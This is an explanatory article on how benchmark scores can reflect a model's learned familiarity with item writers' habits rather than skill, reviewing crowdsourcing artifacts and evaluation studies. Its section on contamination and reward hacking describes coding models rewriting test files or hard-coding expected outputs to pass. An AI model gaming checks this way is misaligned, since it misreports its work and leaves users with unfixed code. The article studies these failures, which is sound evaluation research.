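# How AI models can score well on a benchmark by learning its authors' habits, and how that differs from capability

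## What a benchmark score measures besides skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a fixed way of scoring answers, used to compare AI models. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues review about 110 critical studies and describe a typical benchmark as a dataset that pairs each input with a desired output, plus a metric that turns a model's outputs into a number. Companies publish these numbers when they release a model, and several of the risk provisions in the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks.

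The score on a multiple-choice benchmark is the share of answers that match a key. Scoring is more complicated for coding benchmarks. The SWE-bench family, which many developers treat as the standard, takes bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss its faults, along with the change each project accepted. The model receives the project's code and the text of the report or request, then edits the code. Programs the model cannot see, called hidden tests, run the edited code and check how it behaves. The share of tasks that pass is called the resolution rate.

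Whoever writes a benchmark item chooses its wording, how much information to give and what counts as correct, and people make these choices in regular ways. A model that has seen enough similar material can learn these habits and gain points that do not come from the skill being tested.

A skill, or capability, is success at a kind of task across the ways in which competent people would recognise it as the same task. A programmer who can fix a crash on empty input can fix it whether the bug report is two pages or one line. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues recommend testing models on changes that people mostly handle but models often don't, such as longer numbers in a maths problem or different background details that don't affect the answer. Nobody can observe a capability directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*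 (2026) calls it a construct, a theoretical quantity inferred from measurements that have errors of their own. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks, and Bean and colleagues report that about half did not clearly define what they set out to measure.

### Tasks and presentations

An item consists of a task *t* and a presentation *s*. The task is what needs doing, for instance "stop the program crashing on empty input". The presentation is everything the author settled on top of that: the wording, the information supplied and the rule for marking the result. Write r_M(t, s) for the chance that model M succeeds at task t under presentation s, and P_A(s|t) for how often the benchmark's authors would give task t that presentation. The benchmark score is then an average over the authors' presentations:

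```
Score_A(M) = average over t of  [ sum over s of  P_A(s|t) × r_M(t, s) ]
```

A benchmark usually holds one presentation per task, so each item is a single draw from P_A. People who use the model at work draw from a different distribution, P_U(s|t), because they word the same tasks differently, give more or less detail, and judge the results by their own standards. The model's practical value to them is Score_U(M), the same formula with P_U in place of P_A. Both scores average over the same tasks, so a difference between them cannot come from one set of tasks being harder.

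It can still come from something other than author habits. A user who writes "the export is broken" has not said which export, or what a working one would look like. Anyone would do worse on that request than on a full report, however capable, and it would be wrong to put the whole loss down to a model's having learned the authors' ways. One remedy is to hold the information fixed and change only the wording, as Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, did by varying the two separately for the same coding task and the same accepted fix. The other is to measure how much a capable engineer E loses in moving from the authors' presentations to the users', and subtract it:

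```
Habit part(M) = [Score_A(M) − Score_U(M)] − [Score_A(E) − Score_U(E)]
```

Some invented figures show why the subtraction matters.

| | Authors' presentations | Users' presentations | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable engineer | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Model X | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Model Y | 80 | 55 | 25 |

The two models tie on the benchmark, but Model X loses 2 points more than the engineer on users' requests, while Model Y loses 15 more. The formula counts this extra loss as the habit part. The comparison is fair only if the engineer and the model have the same access to the code and the same freedom to ask questions. Even then, the habit part includes any weakness that shows up only on users' requests, such as trouble with long pasted logs, even if it is unrelated to the benchmark's authors. A positive habit part is therefore a reason to investigate further, but showing that habits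 caused it requires other evidence.

### Habits of wording, completeness and grading

A habit of wording is a regular link between how authors phrase an item and which answer they accept. Suppose a coding benchmark uses the phrase "handle this gracefully" whenever the accepted fix returns an empty list instead of an error. A model that has learned this returns an empty list and passes. A user who types the same phrase may want a warning in the log, and a careful programmer would check how the rest of the code handles such cases before choosing.

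Benchmark authors may habitually include the same kinds of information in every item. If every bug report in a benchmark includes an error trace (the program's printout of where it failed), and the last file in the trace is nearly always the one to change, a model can choose that file without working out the cause of the bug. The shortcut fails when a report has no trace or the trace ends in a file that doesn't need changing.

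A grading habit is a requirement that the scorer enforces but the item doesn't state. Suppose an item asks for a function that lists a project's users, and the hidden tests compare its output with an alphabetical list. A model that has learned that these authors like sorted output passes. An engineer whose function returns the users in the order they joined fails, despite doing everything the item asked for. So a grading habit can lower a capable person's benchmark score as well as raise a model's.

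Making a benchmark longer does not remove the influence of its writers' habits on scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats confusing phrasing as an error specific to each item, and such errors tend to cancel out over many items. A habit is shared by many items, so adding a thousand more from the same writers would only measure its effect more precisely.

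There is some evidence that the way questions are asked and scored affects how models rank. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, they tested whether two benchmarks ranked the models more similarly when they shared a concept or a score format (multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, or free answers graded by another language model). Both made the rankings more similar, with a coefficient of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model did the grading, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the positive effect of concept disappeared. This is good evidence that format affects rankings but weaker evidence that author habits do, because a format can require a skill of its own, such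 as writing an answer rather than picking a letter. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which may drive scores on many benchmarks at once.

### Test-wiseness and irrelevant variance

Educational researchers discussed this problem in human examinees long before anyone tested language models. Thorndike wrote about it in 1951. In 1965 Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined test-wiseness as a person's capacity to use the features and format of a test, or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. They described it as logically independent of knowledge of the subject. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores* (Tsuchihira, 2008) recounts this history and includes items from a test of test-wiseness. One item begins "Mr. Brown's dismissal caused the union's Grievance Committee to" and offers "complaint", "protest", "angry" and "dismissed".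 Only "protest" is grammatical. Another asks why certain tribesmen were easily frightened by soldiers, with the options "not warlike", "non-aggressive", "peace-loving" and "unarmed". The first three mean much the same and cannot all be right, so an examinee who has never heard of the tribe can pick "unarmed".

Features like these are cues that let a test-taker predict the accepted answer without using the skill. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes a test built around six such cues, including the length of the correct option and items that reveal the answer to another item.

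It is less clear how much cues help people. Tsuchihira gave a test-wiseness test to 67 Japanese university students and found a correlation of .38 with their scores on an English listening test, which would account for about 15% of the variation. That figure deserves little weight because the test-wiseness test had low internal consistency (a reliability of .39, where 1 is perfect), and students with better English may have done better on both tests for that reason alone. *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students* (Carter, 1986) bears more directly on benchmarks. Seventh-grade pupils who talked through their answers to a deliberately faulty test were quite proficient at using secondary clues. Teachers' comments suggested that they did not know they supplied any, so author habits need not come from carelessness or bad faith.

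The broader concept, construct-irrelevant variance, comes from Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). It is consistent variation in scores caused by something other than the construct (what the test is meant to measure), including the method of testing. Construct-irrelevant easiness arises when clues in the format let some people answer correctly, or when some people already know the material, as when a sight-reading exercise uses a piece that some of the musicians have practised. Construct-irrelevant difficulty arises when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers fail it. A benchmark's conventions make it harder for a model that has never encountered them and easier for one that knows them well, so both effects can distort the gap between the two models' scores.

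Messick also warned that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant in a test of "mathematical power", which American mathematics teachers had defined to include it.

Programming relies on many conventions that nobody spells out. A competent engineer knows that a change should leave existing functions working for the people who call them, that a new function should follow the naming style of the functions around it, and that a report headed "regression" means that something used to work. An engineer who needed to be told these things would be worse at the job, so a model that has learned them has learned part of the job.

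By the formula above, a convention counts as habit when only the benchmark's authors follow it, because learning it raises Score_A alone. If users rely on the convention as much as the authors do, learning it raises Score_U as well and adds nothing to the gap. Sorting the list of users alphabetically is a habit if it is these authors' taste, and a skill if every similar function in the project sorts its output. The habit part of a score therefore depends on whose requests are being considered. It will be smaller for the maintainers of a project whose bug reports went into the benchmark than for a newcomer who types one line into a chat window. Bean and colleagues give the example of JSON, a strict data format that many benchmarks require for answers. A model that is bad at producing JSON can look incapable of many other things. Its score then understates its reasoning, but the weakness still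 matters to someone whose software reads JSON.

### Contamination and reward hacking

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own items or answers in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a clear case in which a base model from the Chinese company Baidu answered one programming problem and then wrote out the next four in the test set, each with its reference solution, including the original's misspelling "examble". The paper distinguishes contamination from optimising for a benchmark without its test items, which can mean making similar examples, tuning to its answer format or guessing what a grader rewards. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between contamination by individual samples and overtraining on a type of task. Learning author habits belongs with the cases where no test item has leaked,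 because a model can pick them up from the authors' other work or from people who write like them.

*Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) shows how small models' scores rose as they were trained on more benchmark material. Adding only the official training sets, with no test items, doubled scores on Chinese-language tests for models that had seen very little Chinese. One model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 24.18 to 48.62. Adding the test prompts raised scores further. When the test sets were also included, models with 1.3 billion parameters beat models with 65 billion on most tasks. The doubling reflects both some real learning and familiarity with the benchmark, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

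Contamination is hardest to distinguish from learned habits when the habits concern grading. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through a computer's command line, has a task that asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. The task doesn't specify vocal ranges, but its hidden tests check them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro, when prompted to list its instructions, included all four ranges that the tests use. A model could use its knowledge of choral music to guess sensible ranges, which would be skill, or it could have learned what these authors tend to choose, which would be a habit. Listing all four ranges as instructions looks more like exposure to the tests. Across 63 tasks, an automatic judge found unstated test requirements in Kimi K3.1 Pro's ordinary attempts at 9 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. This also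 points to exposure, although a stronger model might simply guess better.

Reward hacking means satisfying the scorer without doing the task. A coding model can do this by rewriting the test file so that every test passes, or by returning the expected output for only the inputs the tests use. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures this behaviour by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A model that relies on author habits usually does the task as those authors intended, which is a problem when someone else wants a different version. Reward hacking and reliance on author habits are harder to tell apart when the habit concerns how little the scorer checks. For example, if a model has learned that the hidden tests cover only the examples in the bug report, and it writes code that handles only those examples, it is relying on a grading habit and leaving the bug unfixed.

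*BAITBENCH* also classifies the ways information about a test can reach a model. Test samples may come from the same source as training samples or be near-duplicates of them. Information can also come through the evaluator, when developers query the same held-out test repeatedly. Author habits spread most easily through a shared source, because one person's questions can end up in both the training and test sets. But they can also spread through the evaluator. A team that trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score is selecting for whatever the scorer rewards, even without training on any test items.

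### What the habit explanation predicts

If authors' habits account for much of a score, the score should fall when new authors write items for the same tasks. The cleanest test is an author-disjoint split, in which nobody who wrote test items also wrote training items. Researchers have run this test on crowdsourced language questions. A fall alone does not prove much, because the new authors may write harder items, or the model may have seen the original items during training.

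A few examples from a new author should then bring much of the score back. This prediction separates the explanations better, because a few examples can convey a convention but can hardly teach programming. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) ran a similar test on mathematics. They gave each model one worked example with its answer, then trained it further on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. In published results, versions of one 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in reasoning had beaten the plain version by about 27 points on average. After these two steps, that lead nearly vanished. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, trained on the output of a stronger model, kept an advantage, as they should if they were more skilled. The results fit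 the habit explanation but don't quite test it, because the second step used far more than a few examples, and the models may have learned the general form of a maths test rather than any author's habits.

The last prediction is that a model that relies on author habits should lose more than a capable engineer does on poorly framed requests. These include underspecified requests, which leave out something needed to fix one acceptable result. The engineer can make up part of the loss by reading the surrounding code, recalling what such users usually want, or asking. A model that has learned to treat requests as full reports from practised writers may do so here too, and fill the gap with whatever the benchmark's authors would have meant. The prediction applies only where the missing information can be recovered. If nothing in the code or the conversation settles what the user wanted, engineer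 and model are both guessing, and comparing their scores would mostly show whose guess happened to match the marking.

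## How question writers leave patterns that trained models learn

The most direct evidence that models learn author habits comes from language-understanding benchmarks that researchers crowdsourced, paying workers on a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to write the items. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used models that were tiny by current standards. But some of the researchers knew who had written each item and could retrain the model at will, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial model today.

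A few people write most of a benchmark's questions. Their instructions, and perhaps a wish to finish quickly, lead them to reuse the same ways of writing, some of which appear more often with particular answers. Training strengthens a model's reliance on any feature that predicts the answer, so these habits can raise its score.

### A few writers and one set of instructions

For *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant obtained the writers' identities for three benchmarks. OpenBookQA consists of multiple-choice questions that workers wrote around given science facts. The five most productive of its 84 writers wrote about 53% of the questions, and one person wrote 24%. In CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the top five of 132 writers wrote about 70%. In MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs, the top five of 380 writers wrote only 22%. Some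 of this concentration is deliberate, since dataset builders often pick a small group of good workers and have them write many items.

For decades, researchers commonly split their data at random into training and test sets, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022). A random split puts a prolific writer's questions in both sets.

The writers usually work from the same instructions, which include a few sample items. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, compared the samples with the finished items in 14 benchmarks. On average, 73% of a benchmark's samples followed one dominant pattern of wording, and so did about 61% of the items that workers then wrote. In Quoref, a test of working out whom or what a passage refers to, about 36% of the samples and 59% of the finished questions began with some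 version of "What is the name". The dominant pattern was much rarer when workers wrote items for two of the benchmarks without seeing any samples, which suggests that it was not just the natural way to ask.

An opening such as "How long" narrows what the benchmark tests, even though it doesn't give the answer away. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on items that followed the dominant pattern, then tested them on both those that followed it and those that didn't. On DROP, a benchmark of numerical reasoning about a passage, the model scored 75.7 on the pattern items and 31.8 on the rest. After training on both kinds, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, so the other items were no harder for a model trained on that kind. Some of the improvement on those items was probably real learning, because a question that doesn't begin "How many" may need a different kind of answer.

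Writers also differ in how many shortcuts they take. For *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 workers to write hard four-option questions about short Wikipedia passages, and collected 1,225. They logged working time and keystrokes, and looked for signs of low effort: writing the correct option first, taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage, copying its words, or reusing the same question form. These signs correlated moderately with workers' scores on puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, so they probably reflect mental shortcuts.

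Malaviya and colleagues then ran partial-input tests, in which a model sees only part of an item, too little to solve it properly. Random guessing would score 25%. A model that saw the passage and options but not the question scored 59.5%, and one that saw the question and options but not the passage scored 42.4%. Both had trained on school examinations and other crowdworkers' questions, not on questions by these 73 people, so any cues they used must be common among question writers. Some of the success may be legitimate, since a model can answer some questions from general knowledge without the passage. But such models did better on questions by the workers who showed the strongest signs of shortcuts, which general knowledge alone would not explain.

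The study gives less support to the idea that time pressure leads workers to take shortcuts. Time and typing only weakly predicted how well the partial-input models did on a worker's questions, and copying and repetition were better predictors. Workers did not take noticeably more shortcuts on longer passages or after writing more questions. Some workers seem to rely on shortcuts more than others, for reasons the study could not identify.

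### Story endings without the story

A writing habit becomes a cue when it appears more often with one answer than another. This can happen even in a benchmark whose builders try to prevent it. In the Story Cloze task, a model reads four sentences of a story and chooses between a sensible ending and a wrong one. The builders had the same worker write both endings so that differences in personal style could not reveal the answer. They also tested nine simple methods, which all scored close to chance.

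Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple statistical classifier on the endings alone, using sentence length, short word sequences and four-character sequences. Given one ending at a time, it classified it as right or wrong with 64.5% accuracy. Given both, it picked the right one 72.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best published system at the time, which also used the story, scored 74.7%.

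The same person wrote both the right and the wrong ending, so the cue must have come from the writing task. People write differently when they are deliberately making up a wrong answer. The wrong endings were slightly shorter, used fewer pronouns and more often began with a name. One was "John was happy about being rejected."

Better instructions may reduce the problem. The creators of COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, told their writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang. Schwartz and colleagues' classifier scored 53.2% on it, where chance is again 50%. COPA has only 1,000 items, though, which may account for part of the difference.

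### Hypothesis-only baselines

The best-known cases come from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the benchmark SNLI, workers saw an image caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. MNLI, also written MultiNLI, extends the method to fiction, letters, telephone speech and other kinds of text.

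Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without knowing the premise. A hypothesis-only baseline is a model that is given only the hypothesis, so in a benchmark free of cues it should do no better than always giving the most common label. In 2018 two groups found that it did far better. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an off-the-shelf classifier whose only input is single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where the most common label gives 34.3%, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MNLI's two test sets, where the most common label gives about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

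Gururangan and colleagues called the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts, regularities that the data collection method leaves in the items. Entailed hypotheses contained vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors", because making a caption less specific is a safe way to write something true. Neutral ones were longer and often added a reason or purpose. Contradictions contained negations and many mentions of sleep. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions, as were all 52 occurrences of "Nobody". Captions mostly describe people doing things, so saying they are asleep is a quick way to contradict a caption.

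SNLI's instructions may have suggested some of these patterns. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample entailment used more general words, "There are animals outdoors", and the sample neutral hypothesis added a purpose, with puppies running "to catch a stick". Both strategies appear throughout the finished data.

A hypothesis-only baseline also misses cues that depend on comparing the hypothesis with the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that appear in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model can exploit this difference by checking for shared words, without understanding either sentence.

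A high hypothesis-only score doesn't always come from a writer's habits. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten benchmarks, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of these, SPR, it scored 86.6%, higher than any published system. Software had generated the SPR hypotheses from templates, so no worker had phrased them to fit a label. The model had instead learned a fact about the world, which sorts of things can be sentient, so it accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign. In another benchmark, automatic word replacement had made many of the non-entailed sentences ungrammatical, and the model probably learned to use that as a cue.

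Like SNLI, MPE draws on image captions, but its hypotheses came from simplified captions, and workers only labelled them. On MPE, the hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label. This suggests that SNLI's cues arise when people write a sentence to fit a label. However, MPE has about 10,000 pairs, compared with SNLI's 550,000, so the model had much less to learn from.

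Gururangan and colleagues tested how far full models, which saw both sentences, relied on the cues. They split the test items into Easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and Hard ones, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the Easy items of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts. The gap suggests some reliance but is a poor measure of how much, because a model that understands both sentences will also get the Easy items right, and the Hard set contains the items on which the cues mislead. The model's score on the Hard items was about twice what guessing would give, so it had also learned to do a good deal of inference.

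Changing the writers' task can remove such cues. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers tried to write hypotheses that a current model would get wrong. Hypothesis-only models did poorly on these items but well on SNLI and MNLI. In the last two of the three rounds, however, a model given both premise and hypothesis barely beat a hypothesis-only one, because the items were very hard for it. A low hypothesis-only score does not show that a benchmark measures skill well.

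### Why training picks up the cues

A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a penalty, called the loss. The usual loss for a labelling task depends only on the probability that the model gave to the correct label:

```
loss = −log( probability the model gave to the correct label )
```

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses this loss to train a hypothesis-only model, as part of a method for making a full model less dependent on artifacts. If three labels are equally likely and a model has no other information, it does best by giving each a probability of one third, for an average loss of 1.10. If the model learned that a hypothesis containing "sleeping" is a contradiction 88% of the time and has each of the other two labels 6% of the time, its average loss on those items would fall to 0.45. The formula does not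 distinguish this improvement from one that comes from reading the premise.

The link doesn't have to be strong. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out how a mild preference in a writer becomes a cue. Take a task with two labels and a word that ought to appear equally often with each. The writer thinks of an item, and if the word turns up with the label that feels wrong for it, she discards the item with probability *r* and thinks of another. Among the items she keeps, the share in which the word goes with the favoured label is

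```
share = 1 / (2 − r)
```

The share is 50% if she never discards anything, about 56% if she discards one such item in five, and 67% if she discards half of them. These shares don't depend on how many items she writes.

A larger dataset makes a weak bias easier to detect. If a word goes with one label 52% of the time, the result is 0.4 standard errors from an even split after 100 occurrences, which is well within chance, but 4 standard errors away after 10,000. Gardner and colleagues applied this kind of test to SNLI and found many more biased words than earlier studies had, including "for", "to" and "there". They then fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model gave a label more probability when the word had a strong statistical link to that label than when the link was weak. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.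 So the model had learned biases too slight for a person to notice. On another inference benchmark, RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points.

Gardner and colleagues go further and treat every link between a single word and a label as spurious, at least when the aim is to test understanding. They give the example of "amazing", which usually means praise in a film review but can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Their standard is stricter than counting a regularity as a habit only when users don't share it. People who post real reviews also use "amazing" mostly as praise, whereas few users would have a reason to contradict a sentence by saying that someone in it is asleep.

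### A worked example with two writers

SNLI's cues are habits that many writers share. A model can gain more if individual writers have habits of their own and it can tell the writers apart. Suppose two people each write half of a set of four-option questions. Anna likes to qualify her correct answers carefully, so the most detailed option is correct in 60% of her questions. Ben pads his wrong answers to make them convincing, so the most detailed option is correct in only 10% of his. A model that knows nothing about the subject could use any of three strategies:

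| Strategy | Anna's questions | Ben's questions | Whole benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess at random | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always pick the most detailed option | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Recognise the writer, then use that writer's habit | 60% | 30% | 45% |

The 30% comes from avoiding the most detailed option. One of Ben's other three options is correct 90% of the time, so a random pick among them succeeds 30% of the time. A model that recognises the writer scores 10 points higher than one that uses the simple rule, but it still hasn't answered any question by knowing the answer.

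The model doesn't need to recognise the writer every time. If it mistakes Anna for Ben, it avoids her detailed option and scores about 13% on her questions, and if it mistakes Ben for Anna, it scores 10% on his. Guessing the writer still raises its average score across both writers if it guesses correctly more than 70% of the time.

A third person, Carla, writes questions in which an option's length is unrelated to whether it is correct. Every strategy in the table scores 25% on them. A model that scored 45% on the benchmark loses 20 points, and someone who saw only the scores might well conclude that Carla's questions were harder.

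### Testing models on writers they have not seen

Geva and colleagues looked for these effects in real data. They took BERT-base, a language model from 2018, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a benchmark's own items. They tested whether knowing who wrote an item helped the model, whether the model could recognise writers from their text, and how well it did on items by writers whose work it had never seen.

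In the first experiment, the researchers added a code to each item identifying its writer. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The code wouldn't help a person answer a science question, so the extra points came from patterns in how each writer wrote questions. Accuracy also rose on MNLI, from 82.9% to 84.5%. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been chance (p = 0.12).

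A benchmark doesn't usually come with such codes, so the gain matters only if a model can work out the writer without them. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to name an item's writer if that person was one of the five most productive, and to answer "other" if not. They scored it with F1, which combines how often its identifications were right with how many of a writer's items it found. A perfect score is 1. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top CommonsenseQA writers and 0.8 for the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for every top MNLI writer. These results show that a model can identify writers from the text, but not that a model learning to answer the questions uses that information.

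Geva and colleagues then tested author-disjoint splits, which keep the test writers out of the training data. For each benchmark, they picked five groups of five writers who had each written few examples. They held out one group at a time, trained on everyone else's examples, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. These figures are noisy. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, and the standard deviations across repeated runs were between 5.5 and 8.5 points. Still, large drops in all five groups are unlikely to be due to chance. Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed.

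| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share written by the top five | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Gain from adding writer codes | 4.2 points | 1.7 points (may be chance) | 1.6 points |
| Change on groups of unseen writers | −23.3 to −12.4 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points | −4.6 to +2.5 points |
| Gain from seeing some of a writer's items | 10 to 20 points | 10 to 20 points | marginal |

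Some writers seem to write harder questions than others. Geva and colleagues held out the questions of each of the five most productive writers in turn. Compared with a random split, the model did worse in about half the cases and better in the others.

To separate difficulty from habit, they moved 10%, 20% or 30% of each of these productive writers' items from the test set to the training set, one writer at a time. They removed other training items at random to keep the total the same. The added items can show the model the writer's habits without making the remaining questions easier. Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five writers on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

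The two-writer example shows how such a rise can happen without any gain in skill. A model trained only on Anna's questions always picks the most detailed option and scores 10% on Ben's, which is worse than guessing. A handful of Ben's questions would teach it to avoid that option, raising its score on the rest to 30%, even though it has learned nothing about the subject.

In the real result, the recovery comes from the most productive writers, while the falls of 12 to 23 points come from small groups of occasional ones, so the experiment does not prove that habit caused those falls. Someone who writes hundreds of questions may also return to the same topics, so the model could have learned some content from the moved items. The result is still strong evidence that difficulty alone cannot explain the scores.

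On MNLI, moving items made almost no difference. Geva and colleagues suggest that this is because MNLI has so many items and they are spread more evenly among writers. The training set includes work by 379 other writers, so it probably already contains most of a new writer's habits, and no single person's habits are common enough to shape what a model learns.

MNLI still contains author habits, since a classifier that sees only the hypothesis scores about 54% on it. Its writers followed the same instructions and settled on many of the same strategies, so examples from a new writer in that group contain the same cues. An author-disjoint split reveals habits that differ between individuals, but it can miss habits the whole group shares.

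### What carries over to today's general models

The size of these effects doesn't carry over to general models. BERT learned the habits of OpenBookQA's writers because Geva and colleagues trained it on thousands of the writers' questions. A general model usually answers a benchmark without this training, unless its developer has included the benchmark's training questions, so it has less chance to learn an individual writer's habits.

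Stronger models also seem to depend less on a particular set of writers. Parmar and colleagues trained models of 220 million and 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on items that followed the dominant pattern. On the six benchmarks where they ran both, the smaller model lost an average of 8.6 points on items outside the pattern and the larger one lost 4.4. Malaviya and colleagues found that moving to new writers made little difference to their model's score. The model learned from fewer than 420 questions in each run and scored about 87%, so most of its skill must have come from earlier training. When the training and test questions came from different, randomly chosen writers, it never scored more than a point lower than with an ordinary random split. In most cases it did a few points worse when all of its training questions came from the writers who took the most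 shortcuts. Even the largest of these models is very small by current standards, so these results are only weak evidence of what happens at today's scale.

The cues are still in the items, and a model can use the common ones without having trained on the benchmark. The partial-input models that scored 59.5% and 42.4% on the 73 workers' questions had learned from questions other people wrote. A general model has read far more questions by far more writers, so it has had ample opportunity to learn how people usually write wrong answers. Evaluators also sometimes put a few solved items from a benchmark into the prompt, and a general model could learn the writers' habits from those, much as BERT did from the moved items. The experiments on BERT can't show whether this happens or how many points it is worth.

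The problem of concentrated authorship may be getting worse, because researchers now also use language models to write items. Proebsting and Poliak (*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, 2025) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on human-written ones. The models also repeated themselves more than crowd workers would. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training pairs, usually as a contradiction.

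GPT-4 shared some habits with the human writers. A classifier trained only on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on new human ones. GPT-4 may have seen SNLI during training, but it was not copying, since its hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same captions. It received the same instructions as the crowdworkers and often used the same strategies, such as making a caption vaguer to write something true.

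## Answering multiple-choice questions from the options alone

In a choices-only test, the model has to choose an answer to a multiple-choice question after seeing only the options. This is the equivalent of a hypothesis-only baseline, which hides the premise of an inference item. The model's score is compared with random guessing or with the majority baseline, which always gives the letter that is most often correct.

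Here is an invented item with its question removed:

- A. It rises.
- B. It falls, because the air presses less hard on the water.
- C. It never changes.
- D. It doubles every hour.

Several features suggest that B is correct. It is the longest option, and writers often need extra words to make the correct answer strictly true. It is also the most specific, being the only one that gives a reason. A and B can't both be true, and an easy way to write a wrong answer is to reverse the right one, so one of them is probably correct. C and D look like distractors, the wrong options that fill out an item. C contains "never", which careful writers avoid in a true statement, and D is absurd.

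Someone who knows a little physics could also choose B by inferring the missing question from the options. The mentions of water and air pressure suggest that the question is about boiling at high altitude, and B correctly describes what happens to the boiling point there. Both people would get the same mark on the choices-only test, and researchers disagree about which of them a language model resembles.

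### What models score without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested four language models on three benchmarks, showing them only the answer options. The benchmarks were ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a short passage continues). Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. The models beat the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most common answer, in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. LLaMA-2 beat it by the most on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed many of the answers.

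Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the answer key. They gave the models each question with four copies of the correct answer, with four blanks, or with no options at all, so that only a model that had memorised the letter could do well. The models beat the majority baseline only once, and barely, so they probably hadn't memorised the letters. But the tests don't rule out that they had memorised the wording of the correct answers, because a model could fail all three tests and still recognise that wording among four different options.

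The second explanation, that some options look right on their own, could not fully explain the models' scores. The models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged each option separately as true or false than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing options. An algebra example in the researchers' slides asks for all the zeros of a polynomial and gives the options "1", "2", "2, 3" and "6". A student who can't solve it could still correctly pick "2, 3" because it is the only option with two numbers.

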